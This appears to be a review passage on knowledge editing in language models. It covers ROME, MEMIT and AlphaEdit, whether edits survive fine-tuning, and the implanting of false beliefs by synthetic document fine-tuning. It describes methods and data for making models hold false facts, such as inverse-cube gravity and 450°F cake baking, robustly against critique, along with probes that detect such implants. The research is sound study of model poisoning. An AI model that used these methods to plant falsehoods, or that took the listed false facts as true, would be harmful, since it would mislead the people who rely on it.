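Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, scored edits both ways. They trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts about 200 entities, with five interchangeable names for each entity and relation, until the models got about 99% of the facts right. They then edited the models with ROME. One set of facts had links spread evenly between entities. In the other, which is more realistic, a few entities had many links. The table gives percentages for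 two sizes of model.

| Facts and model | Paraphrase: new answer beats old | Paraphrase: model gives new answer | Same subject: old answer beats new | Same subject: model gives old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 6 layers | 96 | 95 | 77 | 57 |
| Even, 24 layers | 45 | 17 | 84 | 36 |
| Uneven, 6 layers | 88 | 77 | 83 | 48 |
| Uneven, 24 layers | 93 | 76 | 49 | 17 |

The last two columns concern other facts about the edited subject, which should have stayed the same. In the second row, 84% of them appear to have survived when two probabilities are compared, but the model still gave the right answer for only 36%. For most of the rest, it must have given a third answer. CounterFact's neighborhood score would miss this damage for a second reason, since it tests other subjects with the same relation. Those facts survived at least 99% of the time in these models.

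This contrast fits the prediction that facts about the same subject receive more of the change. Takahashi and colleagues measured how strongly the update acted on each kind of fact, and the effect was always larger for facts that shared the subject, though sometimes only slightly. In the 24-layer models, facts that shared only the relation received nearly 80% as much of the change as facts that shared the subject, and they still survived almost completely. Key overlap therefore explains which facts are more exposed to an edit, but not which answers will change. The models in this experiment learned only three-word sequences, so the amount of damage may be quite different in a model trained on ordinary text.

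### What an edited model writes

People who use an edited model see its answers rather than its probabilities. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME against text from models edited with limited fine-tuning. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They collected 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and used six editing methods to correct the answers that three open models had got wrong. They edited one fact at a time, starting from the original model each time. The methods succeeded about 96% of the time with the scoring that was usual in editing research, but averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat with realistic scoring.

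That average includes GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), which store edits in added components and leave the original weights unchanged. The four methods that change the weights averaged 52%, which is higher than the overall average but still far below 96%. Of these four, ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. AlphaEdit was not tested.

To find what caused the difference, Yang and colleagues changed the scoring in stages, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

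| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

The third row removes a practice called teacher forcing. For example, one question asks whom Grete Stern married, and the new answer is "Horacio Coppola". With teacher forcing, the tester supplies "Horacio" before checking whether the model produces "Coppola", even if the model would have written a different first name. The fourth row removes partial credit for answers that match only some of the tokens.

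The last change has the largest effect. The usual scoring cuts the model's text to the length of the right answer, which hides whatever follows. When Yang and colleagues let the edited model continue, it might keep repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", or answer that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st" and then add "ends at noon on April 2nd". The added date is a factual error, but the repetition is arguably a failure to stop. An editing method that optimizes only the words of a short answer doesn't teach the model what should come next. For ROME, 78.3% is probably closer to how often the edited model could produce the new fact, and 55.6% to how often a user would get a good answer. ROME scored 69.1% in the main experiment, on the same model and under what appear to be the same conditions, so the measured effect of each change is only approximate.

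Rewording lowers these scores further. With realistic scoring, ROME's success on the collected questions fell by 12 to 17 points when the researchers rephrased them. On CounterFact, it fell from 84–88% to 42–49%. The usual scoring gave almost the same results for the reworded CounterFact prompts (42–47%), so the way the model continued or stopped can't explain the drop on CounterFact.

The editing method also affects how much rewording matters. On the collected questions, with the same models and facts as ROME, FT-M lost at most 6 points and gained slightly on Llama-3-8b. Some of ROME's fragility on these questions therefore comes from ROME rather than from how the models store facts. On CounterFact, FT-M lost between 30 and 51 points, so neither method handles every kind of rewording well.

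### Consequences that stay old

If an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model's answer about which country it is in should change too. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. Ren and colleagues call a model's success on such questions portability, and they include questions that use another name for the subject or reverse the relation. They note that many editing studies leave portability out. Yang and colleagues, for example, excluded it because they were interested in updating facts rather than reasoning.

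According to Meng and colleagues, a model stores a fact separately from its reverse, so it takes two edits to change both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". After only the first edit, someone who asks about Seattle's landmark may well get the old answer. The formula suggests that this happens because the question's subject is Seattle, whose key may have little in common with the key for the Space Needle.

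Sample texts from Meng and colleagues show that a model can fail to update the consequences of an edited fact, even in text about the same subject. They edited GPT-2 XL to say that Liberty Island is in Scotland. After an edit with MEND, the model still listed the Statue of Liberty and Ellis Island among the island's surroundings. After an edit with ROME, it named Loch Lomond, so the new location had affected a related answer. But after a ROME edit that made the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote that his parents were from Frankfurt but that he "was born and raised in Hanover". Meng and colleagues judged that this edit had worked well, although the text contradicts the new fact.

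ROME's calculation doesn't ensure that an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. The search for v\* looks for a vector that makes the model write "Paris" after one prompt, but that vector might not lead it to answer "France" when asked for the country. Takahashi and colleagues cite Cohen et al. (2024) as one of two studies which found that editing methods can't consistently produce these ripple effects. They also cite later work showing that the link between the prompt and the new answer can become too strong. The edited model then gives the new answer even to more complex questions that need a different one. For example, it might reply "Paris" when asked for the country.

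Ren and colleagues varied the kind of knowledge, the number of edits and the type of question in their tests. They report that a simple system that retrieves the new fact as text did better in every condition than all the methods that edit parameters.

### What a successful edit says about storage

Meng and colleagues also meant ROME as evidence about where models store facts. They found that edits generalized best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

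Their comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues, who found that tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work, looked at individual facts instead. They measured the success of each edit by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6 of GPT-J, ROME's usual choice for that model, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, slightly the opposite of what one would expect. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success.

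Tracing could do little to improve these results, because ROME's average score was already above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the variation. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrases and similar subjects instead, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another dataset.

They also tried tasks for which a fact's location should matter more, such as erasing the fact or making the model more confident of it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest link appeared when they copied the conditions of causal tracing by adding noise to the subject's name and training the model to give the right answer anyway.

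A plausible explanation is that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. A large enough addition to the hidden state at one layer can outweigh what several other layers contribute, and ROME searches for a vector that has this effect. If so, ROME's success at a layer shows that the layer can supply a fact, but not that it supplied the original one.

Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, partly because an earlier study found that reordering transformer layers makes little difference. If so, we shouldn't expect tracing to predict the best layer to edit for each fact. Hase and colleagues also suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, but they find this surprising. They cite other work in which reordering layers badly damaged a model, which implies that later layers depend on the right information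 from earlier ones.

The case for the last token of the subject's name is stronger than the case for any particular layer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that ROME works better on average at that token than at others, but say a test on individual facts would be more convincing.

An edited fact that fails under rewording is also weak evidence that facts learned in training would fail in the same way. Training may spread a fact over several layers and link it to many phrasings, whereas ROME writes it into one matrix using one prompt. The original fact may still be encoded if the edit only overrides it. CounterFact's scores wouldn't show this, because they measure only whether the new or the original answer is more probable.

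## Whether edits last

People usually change a model again after editing it. They may edit more facts or fine-tune it for a new task, and either can change weights that the first edit depends on. The evidence on how these changes affect the first edit comes from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, most of them released between 2019 and 2024.

### Undoing an edit

The simplest further edit restores the old fact. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, inserted false facts from CounterFact into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then used the same editing method to restore the original answers. They chose not to reload the old weights, which would have undone the edits exactly.

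With ROME, the original answer was again more probable than the false one for 99.9% of facts in both models after the reverse edit. With MEMIT, the figure was 98.9% in GPT-2 XL and 99.7% in GPT-J. These results don't show that the original facts had survived the first edit, because the reverse edit supplies them again.

The reverse edit also doesn't always return the rest of the model to normal. When the researchers edited GPT-J by fine-tuning a single layer, neighborhood success (the score for similar subjects that should keep their answers) was only 10.2%. The reverse edit raised it to 99.3%, but probably without fully restoring the model. CounterFact's neighboring subjects share the original answer, so a reverse edit that also affects them raises the score. For comparison, an unedited GPT-2 XL scores only 78.1%.

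ROME usually left the perplexity of ordinary text almost unchanged, but about 4 edits in 1,000 made the model collapse, in one case multiplying perplexity by 80,000. Reversing these edits didn't repair the damage. The same four facts caused the collapse in both models, including the one about Chicago's twin city. Caddeo and colleagues suspect that the dense links between places are the cause. All four prompts also begin with a short name, and a name with nothing before it may have a key very different from the average that ROME computes. MEMIT caused no such collapses.

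### Many edits in a row

Ren and colleagues compared single edits with sequences of edits to the same model. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a 2025 reasoning model, on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset often used in editing research. SCR, a method that three of the researchers had developed, retrieves the new fact as text.

| Method | New fact correct, one edit (%) | New fact correct, edits in sequence (%) | Unrelated questions, one edit (%) | Unrelated questions, edits in sequence (%) |
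|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 36.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

The unedited model scores only 15.5% on unrelated questions, so this measure evidently counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones. AlphaEdit's 8% is therefore about half the unedited model's score.

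ROME and MEND collapsed in the same way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After a full run through the dataset, the model edited with AlphaEdit still gave the new answer to 69.5% of the original questions and 55.5% of the reworded ones. But it succeeded on only 8.6% of the questions that test consequences of the new facts, use other names or reverse the relation.

Repeated editing can damage more than a model's factual knowledge. After ten ROME edits, the reasoning model's average score on mathematics problems was 2.7 points lower, and after 100 edits the score was close to zero. With AlphaEdit, its performance on mathematics was almost intact after 100 edits.

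Ren and colleagues found that an edited reasoning model could produce the right next word and then return to the outdated fact while reasoning. This suggests that some of the original facts were still encoded after the edit, as one would expect if an edit only overrides them.

### Why small changes might add up

Ren and colleagues trace the collapse to directions that the hidden states hardly use, where even a small edit can be larger than the normal signal. They call this uneven use "dimensional collapse" and suggest that later layers may spread the distortion to unrelated answers.

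The argument needs three assumptions. The hidden states must have such weak directions, each edit must be small enough for a linear approximation to hold, and the directions must stay roughly the same from one edit to the next. If R₁ is the size of one edit's change relative to normal variation, and every edit pushes the same way, then after T edits

R_T ≈ T × R₁

This is the worst case. If the edits' effects were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the distortion would grow with the square root of T, reaching about 32 times R₁ after 1,000 edits. The third assumption also fails in practice, because the weak directions drift quickly as edits accumulate. Ren and colleagues argue that this drift makes the damage worse than the formula predicts.

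Their measurements only partly support the hypothesis. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction in a layer was between 4 million and 128 million times as strong as the weakest. Single-precision arithmetic can't resolve ratios much above 10 million, so if the researchers used it, some of the smallest values may be rounding errors. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions in use, was 76% to 80% of the maximum in the measured layers up to layer 25 and dropped to 25% only in the last layer.

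A single edit with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME changed the hidden states of layers 10 to 30 by the same average amounts, to two decimal places. Three different methods shouldn't match this closely, so the measurement may have picked up something other than the edits.

Ren and colleagues also compared distortion with performance as edits accumulated. Greater distortion was associated with lower success on the edited facts for ROME (a rank correlation of −0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96). For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20, and none of its four correlations with performance was statistically significant. Distortion and damage both tend to grow with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The researchers describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

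### Judging documents after a thousand edits

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, a single-author preprint from September, looks for damage that the usual editing scores miss. The study made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested it on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the unedited model had answered confidently. Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, gave a genuine update, made a plain false claim, or made a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. The score for each case was

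M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A positive score means the model ranks the alternative higher. M varied widely from fact to fact before editing but much less afterward, so the model was treating different cases more alike.

A narrower spread isn't necessarily harmful. Anand therefore also ranked the model's decisions by the size of M, because a system could be set to answer only when the model has a clear preference. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the error rate as the system answers more questions, and higher is worse.

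| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Spread of M for plain false claims, relative to before | Increase in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Random change of matching size | 62.50 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

The first two rows are controls. Repeating the test without an edit reproduced the original results, and a random change of the same size had little effect. In a third control, Anand added noise that lowered the MMLU score to 56.5%, below MEMIT's, but the spread still narrowed far less than with MEMIT. Stronger noise, which cut MMLU to 37.25%, raised AURC by 0.088, slightly less than MEMIT did. General damage therefore doesn't fully explain MEMIT's effects on the spread and AURC.

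It is less clear that editing itself causes the narrowing. The cautious LoRA setting left MMLU unchanged but raised perplexity from 9.8 to 29.0, so the model had changed in other ways. Anand also trained models on the same facts with the answers shuffled. After 100 edits, this produced all of the narrowing seen with a more aggressive LoRA setting, so Anand attributes that narrowing to fine-tuning. After 1,000 edits, the shuffled training ruined the model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning also explains the narrowing under the cautious setting.

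Accuracy also fell when the model answered from retrieved documents, from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after cautious LoRA. Every search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, so the test was harsher than normal use.

AlphaEdit's MMLU score of 27.5% is close to the 25% that guessing would give. With the same 1,000 edits in two other orders, the score was 24.5% and 51.75%, so the collapse does not always happen. After 100 edits there was no loss. Anand estimated the statistics that these methods need from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have given AlphaEdit a less accurate estimate of the directions it has to avoid. MEMIT, which used the same statistics, did not collapse on Qwen but reduced Mistral-7B to 24.25%. Edit success stayed at 100% during these collapses and neighborhood scores looked normal, so checking only those two measures would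 have missed the damage.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

A developer who corrects a fact wants the correction to survive later training, while someone who suspects a malicious edit wants training to remove it. Cheng and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They fine-tuned mainly on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. The table shows how often edits to ZsRE facts succeeded, meaning that the model's top answer was the new one.

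| Model and edits | Before fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 1,000 with MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 with AlphaEdit | 89.81 | 49.97 | 74.62 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1,000 with MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 81.22 |
| Llama 2 7B, 10,000 with MEMIT | 48.62 | 48.64 | 14.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, 1,000 with AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 24.36 |

Most edited models lost some of their edits after fine-tuning, but the size of the loss followed no simple pattern. Full fine-tuning left GPT-J's MEMIT edits almost intact but removed most of Llama 2's. Cheng and colleagues call a drop in edit success from 93.23% to 50.45% the largest they found, although full fine-tuning of the same edited model reduced it to 24.36%. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA, whose questions require more factual knowledge, generally removed more edits than fine-tuning on the commonsense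 data.

The paper's abstract gives a different measure, the edit flip ratio:

flip ratio = (edits that worked before fine-tuning but fail after it) / (edits that worked before)

Its headline figure of 25.27% is the flip ratio after LoRA in the second row of the table. The success rate in that row fell by 39.84 points, or 44% of its starting value, which is more than a flip ratio of 25% would suggest. Partial credit may explain some of the gap. Some success rates for 100 edits are not whole numbers (99.07%, for example), which would be impossible if each edit counted only as a success or a failure. But with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, success fell by 66 points while the reported flip ratio was zero, which partial credit can hardly explain. The success rates are therefore probably more reliable than the flip ratios.

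How well edits seem to last also depends on the test. When Cheng and colleagues used CounterFact instead of ZsRE for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, success after LoRA fine-tuning was 99.16%, slightly higher than before it. But as with fresh edits, a failed edit can count as a success on CounterFact because the score ignores answers other than the old and new ones.

When an edit fails after fine-tuning, the model often gives an answer that is neither the original nor the edited one. For example, after an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, fine-tuning led the model to answer "London". Edits with common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last longer than those with rare ones. A few edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning, perhaps because it removed other edits that had interfered with them.

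### The null space and the unedited layers

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are often easier to remove than MEMIT's because they lie in the null space, the directions that existing facts hardly use. Fine-tuning can overwrite edits there without increasing its own training error.

This explains why training wouldn't preserve the edits, but not why it would damage them. A training step changes a weight matrix along the keys that occur in the training data. If those keys also hardly use the null space, the step should change the matrix very little there. Fine-tuning could instead change the earlier layers, so that the subject's key no longer matches the one AlphaEdit used. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities. AlphaEdit's edits can also survive fine-tuning. After 1,000 edits to GPT-J, full fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's success only from 99.31% to 98.98%.

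Cheng and colleagues also expected edits to survive fine-tuning that changed only the layers AlphaEdit hadn't. The table gives their results for CounterFact edits in Llama 2.

| Layers fine-tuned | Success, 100 edits (%) | Success, 1,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| All | 98.0 | 90.6 |
| Edited layers only | 66.0 | 57.8 |
| Unedited layers only | 72.0 | 60.3 |

On these figures, training only some of the layers removes more edits than training all of them. The researchers' explanation is that when fewer layers can change, each has to change more, which disrupts facts stored across several layers.

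However, the figures for all layers may belong to another model. They are identical to the paper's results for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, whereas its main results for Llama 2 after LoRA or DoRA are 61% to 66% for 100 edits and 52% to 57% for 1,000. If the Llama 2 figures are the right ones, fine-tuning all the layers removes at least as many edits as fine-tuning some of them, as expected. Either way, leaving the edited layers out of fine-tuning didn't protect the edits.

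### Edited facts and pretrained facts

In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) tested whether this fragility is specific to edited facts. They put edited and pretrained facts through the same fine-tuning, using 50 CounterFact facts for editing and 100 others that the model had learned in pretraining. They also removed fine-tuning texts that shared content words with the facts, so that training could not contradict or repeat them.

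The table shows how many facts Llama 3 8B still gave correctly after it was edited and then fine-tuned on instructions. MALMEN, like MEND, trains a separate network to compute the weight changes.

| Editing method | Edited facts retained (%) | Pretrained facts retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4 | 83.1 |
| MALMEN | 81.5 | 81.7 |

The contrast is larger than it looks. Every edit worked at first, so the edited facts started at 100%. The pretrained facts had already dropped to about 80% after the edit, and fine-tuning hardly changed that. So even MALMEN's edits lost more during fine-tuning than the pretrained facts did.

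The early drop is puzzling, because one edit shouldn't make a model lose a fifth of its unrelated facts. Retention was about the same for every editing method, and in GPT-2 XL it was similar after fine-tuning without any edit, so part of the drop may come from how Wen and Zhang measured it.

An edit can fade even when the model initially gives it a high probability. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the probability that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5 to 99.2%, while the unedited model had given the correct answer, Microsoft, only 25.8%. After fine-tuning for little more than one pass through unrelated web text, Apple had fallen to 4.9% and Intel was the top answer. Microsoft didn't return to the top three. Fine-tuning had removed the edit without restoring the original answer, though the study didn't test whether the model still encoded that fact.

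These results are a good reason not to judge how fragile ordinary knowledge is by how fragile edits are. ROME's edits failed far more often than pretrained facts did when the same model went through the same training. But Wen and Zhang chose pretrained facts that the model knew well, with the right answer at least 10 percentage points ahead of the next. Fine-tuning does more damage to facts that a model knows only weakly, and edits may be no more fragile than those facts.

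Wen and Zhang think pretrained facts last longer than edited ones because the model learned them from many phrasings and stored them across several layers, whereas an edit usually relies on one phrasing and a few layers. This fits the experiments with invented biographies, in which varied texts made facts much easier to recall. A direct test would compare how well edits of the same fact survive fine-tuning when made with one phrasing or with several.

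The format of the later training data also matters. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits were among the worst retained after training on web text, film reviews or instructions, but the best retained when the new data consisted of other facts in CounterFact's format.

### Freezing the layers that hold an edit

Wen and Zhang also tried to protect edits in GPT-2 XL by freezing its lower layers during fine-tuning. With the edit in layer 1, retention improved as they froze more layers. When they trained only the layers after layer 40 of 48, edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones. In another test, they made the edit in layer 10 and trained five layers at a time. Retention was lowest when those five were centered on the edited layer.

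This seems to conflict with what Cheng and colleagues found in Llama 2, where edits decayed even though the edited layers stayed fixed. The position of the frozen layers could explain the difference. If everything up to and including the edited layer is frozen, the subject's key stays the same, and the layer still returns the value the edit stored for it. Cheng and colleagues let the layers before the edit change, which can alter the key. The two studies also differ in their models, editing methods and number of edits, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

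Freezing the edited layers limits what the model can learn and slows fine-tuning, because the remaining layers need more training to reach the same result. Cheng and colleagues propose two alternatives that would leave every layer trainable, but they didn't test either. One penalizes changes to the hidden states in the edited layers, and the other removes the part of each fine-tuning update that would act on the edits. Freezing is least practical for a model with many edits, because the edits may occupy so many layers that few are left to train.

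## Implanting facts with documents and removing them by unlearning

Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts outlast edited ones because the model learned them from many phrasings. If so, a new fact should be more robust when the model learns it from many different texts written as if it were true. Synthetic document fine-tuning does this by generating such texts with another language model and fine-tuning on them.

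Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with prompting and weight editing. They measured belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining. The model should use a deeply held fact in tasks where it is only indirectly relevant (generality) and keep to it after reviewing its own answer or being given objections (robustness). Its hidden states should also represent the fact in the same way as true statements. "Belief" is shorthand for these measurements here.

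### Twenty-four false facts

The researchers wrote 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
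| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

Each fact had a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. The description settles questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length under inverse-cube gravity.

They implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using three methods:

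- Prompting: Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Editing: They broke the description into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit.
- Synthetic documents: A language model planned types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then thought up individual documents of each type, wrote them and revised them. The researchers trained the model with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

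The documents were about 500 tokens long, so the model read roughly 20 million tokens about each false fact.

### Baking cakes at 450°F

One of the false facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how generally the model applied it, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, without mentioning the temperature for baking cakes. Finally, they asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built on a chain of assumptions, such as the equipment maintenance budget of bakeries. That budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

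Across the 24 facts, both prompted models and models trained on documents usually used the false fact in all three kinds of task. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were the main exception. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the new facts.

Facts implanted by prompting were much less robust than facts implanted by training on documents. In one test, the researchers told the model it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text written as if the false fact were true. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns. Models trained on documents kept to most of the facts in all three tests, while prompted models often gave them up.

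Despite the warning about false training, a model trained on the false claim that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted and edited models correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

Longer thinking didn't make the model reject the implanted facts either. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions. Up to about 1,200 tokens of thinking made almost no difference, and the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In the cake example, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose the implanted 450°F, so the training had not erased the usual temperature.

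### Reading belief from hidden states

Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. For most implanted facts, the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which dropped their facts under pressure, so passing this probe is poor evidence that a model holds a fact deeply.

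In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any linear probe that could tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these facts and tested it on the other. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

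A model may still believe a falsehood that a probe can detect. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have responded to traces of this style.

### Using a fact or just mentioning it

One weakness of the generality tests is that a model may bring up an implanted fact only because training has made it prominent. When Slocum and colleagues trained models only on synthetic documents, the new facts appeared in answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model asked how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases brought up an invented success story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Similarly, "vermilion" spread to unrelated answers in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

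The researchers reduced the problem by mixing web texts into the training data and by starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to produce. The model could then learn to bring up the fact unprompted mainly after the marker. The final models still mentioned the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

This makes the Fermi estimates harder to interpret. One model had learned that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci ratios. In a published sample answer, it estimated the tuition income of finance programmes and cited this effect as a reason for demand, but none of the numbers in its calculation depended on it. The answer shows that the model could recall the fact when asked about a distant topic, but not that it could reason from it. The self-scrutiny and debate tests are better evidence of sturdiness, because the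 model had to defend the fact and not just mention it.

The comparison with AlphaEdit is also uneven. AlphaEdit links a short subject to a short object, but a claim such as "the amendment passed by 52%-48%" means little without its context, and adding that context can blur the key the edit depends on. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

A small change to the weights can still implant a fact deeply. LoRA limits its change to each weight matrix to a set number of independent directions, and the researchers normally allowed 64. When they allowed only one, as ROME does, training still implanted the facts well if the model went through the documents ten times. The two methods aren't equivalent, because LoRA usually changes many matrices and ROME changes one, but the result suggests that what the model learns from matters more than the size of the update.

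### Why variety and consistency matter more than realism

To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts were used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. A model trained only on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the fact almost as well as one trained on varied texts, but it did much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly. Varied texts had also helped in the experiments on invented people, where they improved recall of the people's attributes.

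Another experiment started with poor documents that contradicted the description, supported it only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised the documents, concentrating on one fault at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the false fact more directly both helped substantially, while making the documents more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to famous experts, invented ones or nobody.

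The researchers put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened only the implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The original model could recognise such documents as false when prompted, but apparently it either didn't use this ability during training or learned the claims anyway.

One kind of framing did prevent the model from adopting the false facts. When the researchers trained it on chats that began with an instruction to pretend the facts were true, it no longer gave the false answers without that instruction. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. If so, what a model learns from a text can stay tied to the situation in which it learned it.

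### Why inverse-cube gravity stays brittle

The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. In another test, models read full descriptions of the true and the false world and had to choose between them. When the implanted claim contradicted basic knowledge, models trained on documents did not reliably choose the false description.

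False facts were easier to implant when the original model already assigned them a higher probability. For most measures, this initial probability explained nearly 60% of the variation among the 24 facts. Less plausible facts also needed more training text. Plausible ones usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and using fewer distinct documents didn't weaken them if the model was trained for just as long. For one implausible claim, cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the share of answers consistent with the claim from 80% to 50%.

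The likely reason is that basic facts have far more support in the training data. The inverse-square law appears in textbooks, worked problems and accounts of planetary orbits, whereas a golfer's career decision appears in comparatively few articles. The documents about inverse-cube gravity therefore contradicted much more of what the model had already learned. On this view, the false law was brittle because the model retained the true one even after training on 20 million tokens of contrary text.

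Documents in the prompt can also override implanted facts. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, many models trained on the false version accepted the true account. The original model accepted false accounts about as readily, so this weakness isn't specific to implanted facts. None of these tests trained the model again, so they don't show whether implanted facts would survive fine-tuning better than edits do.

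### Training a model to believe its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to treat any claim between special tags as its own knowledge. Each training example had a false fact between the tags, followed by a document that assumed it was true. They trained the main model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,025 facts, most with close to 500 documents each. They tested it by putting a new false fact between the tags and then using the model as an ordinary chatbot.

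An answer passed only if it relied on the fact and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. In a separate experiment on simple questions, the success rate for new facts rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The paper elsewhere reports about 54% after 100 facts for answers that never mention the source, so the 65% and 86% figures may include some answers that do mention it. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of answers followed the fact after training, but at most 20% did so without mentioning the prompt, so most of the answers that followed the fact look more like obedience to the prompt than belief.

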